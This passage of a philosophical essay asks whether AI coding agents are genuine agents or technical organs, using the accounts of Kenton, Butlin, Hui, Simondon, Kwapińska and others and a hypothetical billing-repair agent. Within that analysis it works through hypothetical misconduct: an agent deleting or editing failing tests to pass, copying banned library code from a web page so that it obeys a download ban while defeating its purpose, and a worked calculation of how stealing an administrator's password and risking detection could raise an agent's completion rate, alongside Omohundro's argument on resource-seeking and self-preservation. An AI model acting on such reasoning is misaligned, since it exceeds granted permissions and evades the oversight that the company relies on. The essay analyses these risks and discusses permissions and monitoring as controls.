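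3. Cut the edit off from the test. Suppose the test runner always checks last week's copy of the program. No edit can now affect the result, so if passing the test is what moves the agent, changing the date in the test should no longer make any difference to its edits.
4. Cut the date off from the test. Suppose the test passes whatever date the program calculates. If the agent still takes trouble to get the date right, then a correct invoice counts for something in its behaviour. If it stops, the date was only a means of passing.

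A thermostat doesn't adapt to a change like the first one. Kenton and colleagues imagine somebody altering a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat keeps turning the heater on as the room gets colder. The coding agent, by contrast, adapted when the scaffold blocked the library.

Cutting the link between the date and the test is more revealing, because the result isn't obvious. If the training rewarded only passing tests, the agent might well ignore the date, and it might also delete a failing test. On the causal definition it would still be an agent, with a goal that the developer doesn't share. The developer can't tell this from a successful run, since an agent pursuing correct invoices and one pursuing passing tests might make exactly the same edits.

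Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by reinforcement learning aren't agents once training is over, because they no longer adapt when their actions have different effects. On their account, only the system together with its training process is an agent. The coding agent's weights are fixed too, so whether it adapted when the scaffold refused the download depends on what counts as its way of acting. The rule that leads from the log of a run to the next output stayed the same, but the agent's approach to the job changed between the fourth turn and the fifth. Judging by the approach seems fairer. Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can simply tell a person that an action now has different consequences, and a developer can do the same for a coding agent by adding a sentence to its instruction file.

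The result also depends on what the modeller includes. If the modeller left the test out of the billing example, the same procedure would label the date as the goal. Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025), also at DeepMind, argue more generally that any measurement of a system's agency has to be relative to a frame of reference. This suits an organologist, because choosing a frame is much like choosing which whole to study. But that doesn't make every answer equally good, because within a given frame the mouse still adapts and the rock doesn't.

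### Learning to act for later rewards

Butlin cares more about how a system came to behave as it does than about how it would behave. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that agency requires learning. A bird tries pecking at red pellets and finds them good to eat. Its visual system already enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, and because of this correlation, learning makes that state cause pecking. For Dretske, thought controls this behaviour.

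Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its internal patterns that correlate with pictures of pandas came to cause the label "panda" because of that correlation. So AlexNet meets the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. According to Butlin, this is because its outputs don't affect what it receives next, so it can't learn to do one thing for the sake of another. He proposes that something is an agent if it learned to produce its outputs selectively and that learning was sensitive to how an output now makes better results possible later.

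One method of reinforcement learning, Q-learning, shows what this sensitivity looks like. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward will follow if it takes action a in state s. After each action it works out an error and moves the estimate in that direction:

error = R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward it has just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new state, and γ is a number that discounts later rewards. Suppose the system is learning to repair programs, γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at zero, and each update adds half of the error. Opening the right file earns nothing, but editing it afterwards makes a test pass and earns 1. On the first attempt, the estimate for editing rises to 0.5, while the estimate for opening the file stays at zero. On the second attempt, the error for opening the file is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0, or 0.45, so its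 estimate rises to 0.225 even though opening the file has never earned a reward itself.

Engineers often train coding agents by the more direct method of scoring whole attempts, and Butlin accepts methods of this general kind. His example is Monte Carlo control, which averages the total reward that followed each action over many attempts. Such a system needn't represent the results of its actions, but those results still affect what it learns. In 2022 he denied that plain language models were agents, because their outputs never affect their next inputs during pretraining. A coding agent is a language model that has also been trained in a setting where its outputs do affect its next inputs, so it should count as an agent by his criterion, although he didn't discuss such systems.

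He also disagrees with Kenton and colleagues about systems that have stopped learning. Butlin thinks an output is an action because of the process that led to it, so a system with fixed weights is still an agent if it learned in the right way. He accepts the odd consequence that if a firm trained a second coding agent purely to imitate the first, only the first would be an agent, though the two might behave identically on every job. This is awkward for the billing company, which wants to know what its agent will do and may not know how the vendor trained it.

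Planning strengthens the case. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead are capable of something that can reasonably be called action for reasons. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026, *Mind & Language*) treats the ability to model what would happen under different actions as the essential property of an agent. Coding agents often write out something like this before they act, for example that a library is unavailable and that the built-in date functions would do instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a written plan guides the next step.

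### A history of its own

None of these accounts requires much individuality. Thousands of copies of a coding agent could be running at once, and each would qualify. The philosopher Maud van Lier and the physicist Gorka Muñoz-Gil set a stricter standard in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), where they define agents as things that something can be "up to". It can be up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair, and nothing is up to an electric door. They don't require life or consciousness, because that would exclude machines from the outset.

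In their model, an agent's actions depend on its accessible history (what that individual has learned and done), its repertoire of possible actions, which must be able to grow, and its surroundings. The agent's actions change all three in turn. Its initial goals may come from a designer or from nature, so the developer's sentence doesn't disqualify the coding agent. But an agent must also form new goals while pursuing its initial ones. Capuchin monkeys, for instance, learn from other monkeys to crack open food with a stone, and may then start trying to crack open all sorts of other objects.

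Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil compare two systems from 2023. Coscientist was a language model connected to a web search, a reader for manuals, a program runner and laboratory equipment. Given a one-line request, it looked up a chemical reaction, calculated the quantities and ran the experiment. But its four tools were fixed, and after each experiment it returned to its initial instructions and kept no memory of what it had done. The other system was a simulated town of language models that kept a running memory and periodically summarised it. When the researchers prompted one of them to organise a Valentine's party, it invited nine others, and those who accepted changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that these characters could count as genuine agents inside the simulation, but not outside it. They expected that a system with the townspeople's memory and an expandable version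 of Coscientist's tools would qualify, and that one might exist by the time their article appeared.

The coding agent in the billing run falls short because its history lasts only a few minutes and it takes up no goal that outlasts the job. An agent that kept notes on the project for months and wrote small programs to use later would come closer. Suppose its notes recorded that changes to the calendar code often break the December invoices, and it began checking those invoices on every job, whatever the developer had asked for. A human employee who did the same would probably get credit for taking an interest. It isn't clear whether to call the agent's behavior a new goal or a good habit, and van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model doesn't sharply distinguish the two.

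### What long tasks need

The developer asked only for a passing test, but to get there the agent read the file, requested a library and ran the full set of tests. Such steps are subgoals, and longer jobs have more of them. Some subgoals are useful for almost any job. Information, money, computing time and passwords can help with both curing a disease and rebuilding a billing system, and whoever does either job has to keep going long enough to finish. Kenton and colleagues mention this as a reason to worry about capable agents, citing Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that very different AI systems would tend to acquire resources and preserve themselves. If he is right, a system that is good at choosing means may come to seek these things whatever its goal, even if nobody asked it to.

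A hypothetical calculation shows why the length of a task matters. Suppose that in each hour of work, an agent has a 10% chance of needing something its permissions don't allow, which ends the run. It completes a one-hour job 90% of the time, but a ten-hour job only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). Suppose it could instead obtain an administrator's password at the start, with a 15% chance that somebody notices and stops the run. If nobody does, it always finishes, so it completes a job of any length 85% of the time. Getting the password slightly lowers its chance of finishing the one-hour job but more than doubles its chance of finishing the ten-hour job. The agent has the same goal in both cases, and the argument doesn't assume that it likes power.

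An agent could learn subgoals like this without anyone planning it. In Q-learning, credit passes back from the finished job to the step that obtained the password, just as it passed back to opening the file. If the training tasks are long and the checker scores only the result, a step that helps with many tasks will be rewarded in many of them. This is a problem for the organ view, because a company can list the functions it wants an agent to perform, but the list won't include the subgoals the agent learns in training.

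The argument shows only that access would be useful, and a particular agent may never have learned this or may not act on it. The result also depends on the risk of taking access. If somebody noticed the stolen password 70% of the time, the agent would finish only 30% of its ten-hour jobs by stealing it, fewer than it would finish without it. People control that risk through permissions and monitoring, and they can make asking for access a better option than taking it. Many jobs are also bounded. Once the billing tests pass, the scaffold ends the loop and the agent has no further use for a password, so the argument applies better to open-ended objectives such as keeping a company's costs down.

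The calculation also assumes that the agent picks whatever gives it the best chance of success. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists as a dogma the hypothesis that all goals can be thought of as maximising a reward signal. If some goals aren't like that, a system could pursue an end competently without treating everything else as a possible means to it. A good accountant, for example, doesn't calculate the odds of getting away with fraud each time she closes the books. Subgoals of this kind can appear in a competent agent, but training might produce agents like her, so the argument doesn't show that they must.

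### Firms and thermostats

An organologist could reply that these definitions count too many things as agents to settle whether an AI agent is an organ. Kenton and colleagues' own example of an agent is a firm. The billing company and its coding agent would therefore both be agents, and the coding agent would still be part of the company. The definition by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit is just as broad. As *Beyond Personhood* (2024) recounts it, an agent needs states that represent its surroundings, states that motivate it and the ability to intervene. List and Pettit's standard example is a simple robot, and a robot arm told to move a bowl to the sink would also qualify.

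Kenton and colleagues count even a thermostat as an agent if one includes the people who made it, because its makers would have designed it differently for a device that cools. They add that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. An organologist could agree, since general organology studies how people and artefacts adapt together. The organologist could then grant the coding agent this kind of agency without changing anything else in the account.

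Some writers would accept a broad concept of agency. Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025), introducing the collection *Vectoral Agents*, object to reserving agency for human beings and disregarding technical systems, animals and inorganic matter. But if inorganic matter has agency too, agency doesn't distinguish a coding agent from an axe, so this view doesn't help the case that AI agents are more than organs.

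A better answer is that a broad term can still exclude things. "Technical organ" covers everything from a flint to a language model, so it is at least as broad as "agent", and organologists rightly don't regard it as empty. The causal definition of an agent excludes a rock, and it excludes an axe or a printed page considered by itself. The thermostat example also suggests comparing the things that do count by how much has to be included before the system adapts, although Kenton and colleagues don't use it for this. An axe has to be taken together with the toolmaker, who would shape the next one differently, a thermostat with its designers, and a game-playing program with fixed weights with its training process. For the coding agent, a model, a scaffold and the log of a single run are enough.

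Having many parts does not prevent an agent from having a goal. Nobody in the billing company need want exactly what the company pursues, and no single neuron in the developer's brain wants the test to pass. An organologist might still object that a model, a scaffold and a log are several things, and that none of them has a goal. Benjamin Bratton, a theorist of technology, agrees that an agent is several things. In *Agentworld*, he describes it as an assemblage of model, memory, permissions, tools and other components that merely looks like a single character to its user. He also thinks that agents "pretend to be 'tools'" because people have prepared that role for them, which is nearly the reverse of Simondon's complaint that people mistake machines for doubles of themselves.

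Describing the AI as an agent also changes what the company checks. The company banned downloads because it didn't want code from strangers in its billing program. Someone who thinks only about the agent's function will check that the ban works and that the invoices are right. Someone who expects the agent to look for another route will also ask whether it could find the library's code on a web page and copy it into the project line by line. That would obey the ban but defeat its purpose, and the tests would still pass. The organologist can rightly say that the ban, its purpose and the agent all belong to one arrangement that the company has to look after, but the company will look after it badly if it doesn't expect the agent to try the web page.

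## The case for revising organology: machines that organise themselves

A company that expects its coding agent to look for a way round the ban on downloads is already treating it differently from a plough. Some philosophers would revise the theory of organs rather than stop calling such an agent an organ, because they think Stiegler tied organs too closely to human beings. They go back to older ideas about nature and machines, in which a part can also help to organise the whole it belongs to.

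### Influence without agency

Kamila Kwapińska (2022), a political theorist at the University of Kent, notes in *Technological Evolution and the Political Agency of Artificial Intelligence* that the Obama administration in 2016 and the European Commission in 2021 both described AI in terms of evolution without making clear what they meant by it. The Commission, for example, called AI a "fast-evolving family of technologies". Kwapińska thinks lawmakers should hold the people who design and sell AI responsible, but that they also need an account of AI's own agency. She looks for one first in general organology.

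Kwapińska finds a theory of autonomy in Stiegler's work, but only for people, who gain it by adopting their dependence on techniques thoughtfully. She reads Stiegler as saying that this requires desire, which attaches people to things that nobody can count or compare, such as justice or a god. AI handles only what it can calculate, so in Stiegler's vocabulary it "subsists", and only beings that desire "exist". AI can't take part in dialogue either, because people in a dialogue change one another, whereas AI passes on knowledge without learning in that way. In her summary, technology has "influence, but not agency".

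Kwapińska relies partly on a sentence in which Stiegler lists his three levels and calls the social one "the organizational level". She takes this to mean that only the social level organises anything, so that a technical organ is always a tool. But in the same passage Stiegler speaks of organic organs, technical organs and social organisations, so he may simply have meant the level of schools, courts and companies. He also held that artificial organs shape those organisations in turn, which makes his view less narrow than Kwapińska suggests. He still denied that machines can interpret or decide, however, and her points about desire don't depend on the sentence about levels.

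Kwapińska concludes that on Stiegler's account agency is always human, AI merely subsists, and the powers of matter count only for their role in human evolution. She doesn't discuss AI agents, but these limits might matter in cases like the chain of three agents that turned a customer's complaint into a new billing rule. The company now bills everyone differently, though no person decided that it should. On this account the agents only influenced the company, yet it is hard to say who or what else reorganised it.

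### Schelling and the crystal

Her alternative comes from the German Romantic philosopher Friedrich Schelling, who treats nature as one productive process whose products never quite stop forming. On this view, society and technology are part of nature, whereas Stiegler treats them as levels parallel to it. An organ, for Schelling, is any element that helps to make up the system. It passes something on to the other elements while also altering the system as functions change. Because the organs are the structure, the gap between an organ and an organisation disappears.

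Schelling also wrote of a technical drive in nature, which crystallisation illustrates. Molecules in a saturated solution settle on a seed crystal in a regular pattern, and each layer determines where the next can go. Nobody shapes the crystal from outside. Mechanical processes like this are as much a part of growth as anything in an animal, so calling AI mechanical isn't enough to dismiss it. Schelling also finds desire wherever a thing strives to preserve itself in its particular form. Kwapińska can then answer each of the limits she found in Stiegler by holding that non-human beings have agency, that AI can exist, and that matter's power to form itself belongs to nature as a whole. She accepts that no being is completely independent, since the rest of the system always constrains it.

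This seems to count too many things as agents. If someone chips the corner off a crystal and puts it back in the solution, the corner usually grows again. If that is enough for agency, a coding agent has agency, but so do the silicon it runs on and table salt. That would not help a regulator decide whether to treat AI differently from a spreadsheet. The causal test is more useful here. The mouse on the icy floor learned to go the other way when the experimenter moved the cheese, but a crystal keeps growing in the same pattern whatever its growth leads to.

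Kwapińska can reply that agency comes in degrees. She mentions two ways of measuring it, which give different results for AI. The first, which she takes from a former student of Stiegler's, is how well a thing copes with accidents. The coding agent ranks far above the crystal on this measure, because it found another way when the scaffold blocked the download. The second is how far a thing creates itself, which she treats as a measure of its autonomy within a system. The crystal does better on this one, because it builds itself out of what surrounds it, whereas the vendor's training program set the agent's weights. Coping with accidents is the more promising measure for AI.

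### Yuk Hui's spiral

Yuk Hui studied computer engineering in Hong Kong and then wrote his doctorate in London, where Stiegler taught him. His central term is recursivity. Programmers call a procedure recursive when it applies itself. To count the files in a folder, for example, a program can count the loose files and then run the same procedure on each subfolder. In a 2019 interview with the media theorist Geert Lovink, Hui said that as a student he was fascinated by how a few lines of this kind could replace a much longer program. In his philosophical sense, the loop is more like a spiral, because each pass differs from the one before and accidents help determine where it goes. The file counter isn't recursive in this fuller sense, because it follows the same rule whatever it finds.

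Hui contrasts recursive processes with linear ones. When one gear in a mechanical watch fails, the whole watch stops, whereas a living thing can often absorb an accident and even benefit from it. He traces the idea to Kant's *Critique of Judgment* of 1790. Kant distinguished applying a known rule from looking for a rule that fits the case at hand, which he called reflective judgement. A botanist applies a known rule when identifying a plant from a handbook, but uses reflective judgement when working out what an unknown plant is related to. In the 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others founded cybernetics, the study of systems that adjust their behaviour in response to its results. Wiener claimed that feedback machines had ended the old quarrel between people who explained life mechanically and people who thought it needed a principle of its own. Hui largely agrees, and says that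 computers and phones are "becoming organic", meaning that they take on a kind of causality that philosophers once found only in living things.

Hui's examples are mostly chatbots and platforms, so applying this to coding agents goes beyond what he wrote. A coding agent involves at least two loops. The loop within a job absorbed an accident, the refused download, without changing the model's weights. The training loop does change them, but the vendor runs it before the billing company gets the agent.

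An intermediate case fits Hui's description better. Suppose the agent adds a line to the project's instruction file, noting that the company blocks downloads and that repairs should use built-in functions. A week later, another copy of the agent starts work with that line in its input. An accident has become a rule that nobody at the company wrote, though the developer can delete the line if she notices it.

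An experiment described by Raffaele Andrea Buono suggests that a machine can cope with an accident without learning much from it. Buono spent 18 months doing fieldwork in a laboratory that works on robotics, AI and neuroscience, and he described the experiment for *Simondon and AI*, a panel convened by Iapaolo, Aires and Rella (2025). It involved a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its inputs into a few numbers and rebuilds them from those numbers. Buono asks what happens to a purple pixel when the network has neatly arranged reds and blues. A person might conclude that the division was too simple, but he argues that models of this kind keep readjusting their numbers in a way that flattens the difference. He wasn't studying agents, which are trained quite differently.

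### Who organises whom

Stiegler classes both flint axes and computer chips as organised inorganic matter. Hui thinks that this category no longer covers the largest systems. His book *Recursivity and Contingency* (2019) has a chapter called "Organized Inorganic" followed by one called "Organizing Inorganic". In *Machine and Sovereignty*, Hui (2024) explains that tools and instruments are organised, whereas platforms such as Google, Facebook, Tencent and Alibaba do the organising. He told Lovink that such systems have become "the organizing agents of human lives and social orders".

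Hui's claim is mainly about what machines do to people, rather than how they organise themselves. A machine can do either without the other. A ticket machine in a shop organises the customers without learning anything, while a chess program that trains overnight by playing against itself changes a great deal and organises nobody. The vendor's service is therefore a better example of what Hui has in mind than one coding agent on one developer's screen, because it affects how thousands of companies treat a failing test. The chain of agents that changed the billing rule is a smaller example.

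Hui still refuses to call these machines organisms. When Romero Contreras (2025) asked him about self-referring systems in *Técnica, individuación y mediación*, he said that calling a machine a living being would be absurd. In his view, a machine is always becoming organic but will never be identical to something alive. His reason comes from Simondon, who thought that a living being is already "concrete" while a machine only becomes more so. A thing is concrete to the extent that its parts do several jobs at once and depend on one another, as skin keeps water in, keeps germs out and helps to cool the body. This fairly describes how present machines differ from animals, but it is weaker support for "never", because Hui doesn't say why a machine that keeps getting more concrete must always fall short.

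Hui doesn't think that machines necessarily improve by becoming organic. The biologist Francisco Varela had hoped that cyberneticians would turn from machines for control to autonomous systems that create their own meanings. Hui answers that such autonomy only makes a system better at handling accidents and modelling norms. It doesn't make the people who live with the system any freer. Philosophers since Kant had often defended living wholes against mechanical ones, but Hui told Lovink that organic thinking has a totalising tendency of its own, and that engineers are now building it into social credit systems and other devices. So he doesn't think critics can object to AI simply by calling it mechanical.

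### What Hui has said since ChatGPT

In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) applies this to the best-known argument against machine understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a room, answering notes in Chinese by following a rulebook in English. People outside would think he understood Chinese, but he wouldn't. Hui thinks this argument works against an eighteenth-century automaton but not against machines that improve their own way of deciding. He grants such machines a basic form of reflection, but says it is purely formal and not enough for dealing with content. He also calls the technological singularity, the supposed point at which machines escape human control, a misleading and harmful myth.

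In the same essay, Hui points out that learning machines still need people to tell them which decisions were right, and that these people are often low-paid workers in developing countries. This only partly applies to coding agents, because programs score many of their attempts in training. People still choose the tasks and write the scoring programs, but they do so earlier, and far fewer of them are needed for each decision the machine gets right.

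By 2025 Hui was saying that people can deal with AI only from the standpoint of organology. He told Romero Contreras that AI is an artificial organ. He would let ChatGPT edit a paragraph, but he couldn't ask it to write his essay, because he writes from intuition, mood and political concern as well as from stored information. He distinguishes positive organology, in which new organs help people to develop, from negative organology, in which those organs disturb body and soul, as addictive apps do.

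His most recent book is *Kant Machine* (2026). According to a *Book Review*, he asks what could count as an intelligent machine, whether machines can be moral, and whether there is an algorithm for perpetual peace. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *Philosopher of technology Yuk Hui* (2026), which covers an interview he gave in July, highlights his objection to the assumption that larger datasets will automatically make machines more knowing. He cites Jorge Luis Borges's story about Funes, a man who remembers everything and can hardly think, because thinking requires leaving out details. Hui has revised Stiegler's categories a good deal, but he still calls AI an organ.

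### Who holds the tools

Hui's contrast between tools and systems builds on Simondon's 1958 book *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects*. Simondon distinguished between technical elements, such as a drill bit, technical individuals, such as a complete machine, and ensembles, such as a factory or laboratory full of machines. Before industrial machines, he thought, the craftsman was the technical individual in a workshop. The craftsman held the tools, felt the material resist and corrected his grip, so his body gave a chisel the conditions it needed to work. When machines began to carry the tools themselves, they replaced him as the technical individual.

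A machine is a technical individual if it has an associated milieu, meaning surroundings that it makes part of its own operation and that keep it stable. *Machine and Sovereignty* gives Simondon's example of the Guimbal turbine, which uses the river that drives it as its coolant. A faster current makes the turbine generate more electricity and therefore more heat, but it also carries the heat away. An air-cooled turbine would be more likely to burn out.

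Neither Simondon nor Hui discussed coding agents in these terms, but an agent looks like a strong candidate. The developer used to be in the craftsman's position, reading the error message, picking a tool, looking at the result and trying again. In the billing run, the agent did all of this, while the developer typed one sentence at the start and read two at the end. Choosing among tools is arguably more than most machine tools do, since a lathe holds its cutter but doesn't choose it.

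On the other hand, people designed the agent's surroundings to suit it, down to the tool descriptions and the instruction file. That alone can't disqualify the agent, since engineers also have to prepare the site for a turbine. Fabio Iapaolo, one of the convenors of the 2025 panel, makes a similar point about self-driving cars, which depend on the streets they use and also turn them into places where such cars can work. The question is whether the agent's own activity helps to maintain the surroundings that steady it.

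The invoice run gives mixed evidence. When the agent's repair broke the December invoices, an older test failed and the agent corrected its work. The agent was changing the project, and the project also kept the agent from going wrong, much as the river both drives and cools the turbine. But this depended on a test that somebody at the company had written. If the team asked the agent to add a test with every repair, its work would help keep later runs from going wrong, and it would come closer to sustaining its own milieu.

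However, tests can contain the same mistakes as the code. If the agent wrongly took one month after 31 January to be 3 March, it would probably write a test requiring 3 March, and its surroundings would then reinforce the error. By contrast, the river cools the turbine whether or not anyone understands the physics. A turbine also can't stop the river, but an agent allowed to edit tests can delete one that would have corrected it.

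A long run creates a problem similar to the turbine's heat, because the log eventually outgrows the context window. The scaffold's summaries let the run continue without anyone stepping in, so the model doesn't manage this alone. If anything here is a technical individual, it is probably the model together with its scaffold and the project, just as the turbine has to be taken together with its river.

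Some writers go further. In *Simondon today*, Saitta (2024) tests Simondon's concepts on the rational agents of AI research. He argues that the digital subject is a technical individual distinct from the human one, and thinks it interferes with the process by which people become individuals. Matt Ratto and Sarah Gram, who also contributed to the 2025 panel, want to stop picturing AI as a technical individual that is humanity's adversary. They prefer to think of generative AI as an "open machine" that people can intervene in and transform. The billing company's agent is open in some respects, since the team can rewrite the instruction file and the permissions, but it usually can't change the weights.

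### Has a threshold been crossed?

Ludovico Rella, a researcher at Durham University and another convenor, asked the panel about agents, meaning generative algorithms that can browse the internet or take control of a laptop. He asked what separates an agentic algorithm from one that isn't, whether crossing that threshold makes it an individual, and what sort of environment agents inhabit. Simondon called the process of becoming an individual "individuation", and thought it always happens in relation to a milieu. He also thought that technical objects have their own mode of existence, or way of being. Rella's question is therefore whether agents exist in a different way from earlier algorithms, which is separate from whether they do more.

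Iapaolo, Aires and Rella (2026), in *AI after Simondon*, reported on the discussion and left the question open. They wanted to use the idea of individuation without suggesting that machines are persons. They also warned that Simondon's concepts may not carry over neatly, because he was responding to particular machines and disputes of the mid-twentieth century.

A model that answers questions in a chat window can, in a scaffold with access to a project, change files, receive error messages and try something else. The weights are the same in both settings, although training on tasks has made them much better suited to the second. If there is a threshold, it seems to lie partly in the relation between a model and its surroundings, which is where Simondon's theory would suggest looking. The threshold is less dramatic than "a new mode of existence" sounds, because the billing company can move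 the model across it by granting permissions and back by withdrawing them.

### What Stiegler's defenders can accept

Both sides draw on Simondon. In an abstract for the University of Lisbon's *Individuating Simondon* (2024), Alombert uses Simondon's criticism of analogies between automata and living beings to question the phrase "machine learning". She presents Stiegler as extending Simondon by showing that technical objects are prostheses that can harm as well as help. Erkan, in *A Promethean Philosophy of External Technologies, Empiricism, & the Concept*, sides with Simondon against Stiegler. He thinks that treating media as extensions of the mind isn't enough to demystify deep learning.

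An organologist can easily accept the story of the displaced craftsman, because his knowledge passed into a machine. It is harder to accept that, if the model now chooses and handles the tools, the agent doesn't extend the developer's hand as a chisel extends a carpenter's. Stiegler's defenders can still call the agent an organ of the company, but they would have to stop describing it mainly as the developer's tool. They would presumably reject Saitta's digital subject as another version of the robot myth.

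They can adopt most of what Hui says about platforms, since Stiegler himself wrote that individuals have become functions of a planetary exorganism. Hui's worry about speed also suits them. He quotes the philosopher Henri Bergson, who said during the First World War that machines had suddenly enlarged humanity's body while its soul stayed the same size. He also quotes Wiener, who warned in 1960 that learning machines work so much faster than people that the two don't fit together easily. A developer has this problem if a coding agent proposes forty changes a day and she has time to read only ten.

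Reflective judgement is a more serious problem for them. Stiegler's example of interpretation was the judge whose rulings gradually change what a statute means, which looks a lot like starting from a case and looking for the rule. If training a model does something similar, his distinction between calculating and deciding becomes hard to defend. Hui gives them some support. He calls machine reflection purely formal, and he told Romero Contreras that AI has no reason in Kant's sense, because reason also works with ideas such as freedom, which nobody can prove or reduce to an algorithm. But in the 2023 essay he discussed the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith's view that AI can reckon but can't judge, and said it was hard to know how much longer the distinction would last. He suggested that people had perhaps spent too much effort on telling machines and humans apart.

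Kwapińska's position is the hardest for them to accommodate. They can concede that Stiegler needs a better argument for denying that technical organs organise anything, and that a chain of agents can change a company's rules without anyone having decided on the change. They can't accept her view, taken from Schelling, that each new difference in nature lets the system rise to a higher level of organisation. Stiegler thought that the wholes people build tend towards disorder unless people look after them. If a new billing rule is nature organising itself, it is hard to see why anyone should ask whether it is a bad rule. Kwapińska doesn't draw that conclusion, and she wants AI regulated, but her reasons for regulating it don't come from Schelling. She recommends using the two theories separately or together, depending on the question. But they imply opposite answers about whether AI has agency,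 so a company asking whether its agents had changed the billing rule would have to choose between them.

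## Whether an agent's goals are its own

An organologist can grant that the coding agent pursues goals but say that it borrows them all from the developer and the engineers who chose its training tasks. Most employees also work towards borrowed goals, though, and we don't say that they have no goals. So it isn't obvious what makes a goal belong to whoever or whatever pursues it, or whether its origin matters.

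### A bacterium, a patient and a chatbot

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, set a demanding standard. They concede that language models count as agents on some theories of mind. If thinking is processing information, then a model that reads a forecast of rain and concludes that somebody should take an umbrella is already doing the essential thing. They prefer the enactive approach, which holds that minds grow out of the activity of living bodies, and they take from it three conditions for autonomous agency:

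- Individuality: the thing produces itself, or at least keeps itself going, and in doing so separates itself from its surroundings.
- Normativity: because it could fail to keep itself going, some things are good for it and others are bad, whatever anybody else thinks.
- Interactional asymmetry: what passes between the thing and its surroundings comes mainly from the thing, which acts in the light of those norms.

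A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all of these conditions. Its metabolism makes the molecules it consists of, including the membrane around it. Sugar is good for it and some chemicals are poisonous, because it has to keep its metabolism going. It also meets the asymmetry condition, because it does the swimming itself. Asymmetry has to be a separate condition because someone else can act to meet an individual's own needs, as when a nurse cares for a hospital patient.

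Barandiaran and Almendros find that a language model fails on individuality, because people make it and keep it running, and its own activity leaves it unchanged. It is even hard to say what the individual would be, because the text passing through the model changes at every step, the weights stay the same, and the chips work the same way whatever program they run. The model fails on normativity because nothing can go well or badly for it. Engineers choose the formula that measures its errors in training. In use, ChatGPT can often find a mistake in its answer when asked to look, but otherwise it carries on past the mistake.

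The model only partly fails the asymmetry condition. A prompt sets it going, and each output follows from the input. But each output also becomes part of the next input, so the model helps shape the conditions that determine its later outputs. Barandiaran and Almendros call such a system a "library-that-talks". They explain the apparent purpose in its text by the purposes of the people who wrote the library, but they don't conclude that the system is trivial.

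Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, reaches a similar conclusion from biology and holds it more firmly. A cell makes its own enzymes and membranes through processes that depend on one another. Its basic goal is to keep doing this, and nobody gave it that goal. An algorithm, by contrast, always acts on behalf of a person or an organisation. Jaeger allows that a program can choose among tasks without anyone intervening, and that engineers now specify objectives very indirectly, through huge datasets. He still thinks the goals come from outside and that "agent" is a misnomer.

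He adds two other differences. A computer's designers separate its software from its hardware so that one machine can run any program. The two aren't separate in a cell, whose genes code for the enzymes that read them. Organisms also live in what he calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and it's often unclear what the problem is, while an algorithm operates in a small world, where everything is well defined.

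The small-world argument looks weak for coding agents. The developer didn't say whether the agent could change the test, and the agent had to deal with a refusal that she hadn't mentioned. Jaeger could reply that all of this reached the model as tokens from a fixed list, but people also use a fixed alphabet to describe their least well-defined problems.

Self-manufacture is a better argument, though the phrase "from outside" doesn't express it well. Jaeger accepts that natural selection often produces an organism's goal-oriented behaviour. No bacterium decided to value sugar, so its goals also have a history that began before it existed. But the bacterium's goals serve its own survival, while the coding agent's goals serve the company's. The argument is therefore about who benefits, and an organism's goals don't always benefit the organism. A honeybee that stings a badger to defend the hive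 usually dies. Jaeger explains most such sacrifices by the benefit to relatives, which means that a creature can pursue a goal that benefits its group. An organologist might therefore consider the bee a fairly good model for an agent in a company.

### Six months on the billing program

Neither paper covers an agent that works on one thing for months. Barandiaran and Almendros discuss the additions that turn a chatbot into an agent, such as external memory, planning and tools. They compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. But they thought it too early to say whether such systems could even function as if they were agents, because errors accumulate when no person catches them. If each step goes right 98% of the time, the chance of completing fifty steps without a mistake is about 36%. Agents that run tests and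 correct themselves avoid much of this problem.

Suppose the billing company asks its agent to keep the billing program working for six months. A timer starts the agent each morning. The agent reads its notes, the test results and any customer complaints, picks something to work on, and updates its notes before it stops.

This agent largely meets the asymmetry condition. After a few weeks, most of what the model receives each day is text that an earlier run wrote or requested, and the developer's original instruction is a tiny part. A timer starts the agent, but that doesn't rule out asymmetry, since an alarm clock also starts the developer's day.

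Normativity is harder to judge. The agent now looks for mistakes without being asked, because its notes include an instruction to check the December invoices. The complaint that ChatGPT carries on past its errors therefore doesn't apply to it. But a wrong invoice is bad for the company and its customers, not for the agent. The limit on each run is a better candidate for a norm of the agent's own. The scaffold stops the agent if it uses up its budget, so saving money might look like an animal's efforts to stay alive. The comparison fails when the work goes well, because the agent then ends the run itself, whereas on Jaeger's account everything else an organism does serves to keep it from stopping.

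Barandiaran and Almendros think that habits, as well as metabolism, can meet the condition of individuality. In their view, a person is also a mesh of habits, which survive because the person keeps exercising them and which bring their own norms. Their example is a philosopher who struggles to get a sentence right because he sees himself as a philosopher. The agent's notes are a little like habits, since they come from its work and shape its later work. But unlike habits, which fade without exercise, the notes stay in their file whether or not the agent uses them.

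An engineer could change that by having the scaffold delete any note that no run has used for a month. The remaining notes would be those that the agent's own activity keeps in use, and they would in turn sustain that activity. This self-sustaining pattern would be weak, because the developer could delete the file with one command and nothing in the agent's work would be likely to protect it. Still, this change in organisation brings the agent closer to individuality without a larger model, which fits Jaeger's claim that agency is a matter of organisation and not of scale.

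### Sentences that nobody quite wrote

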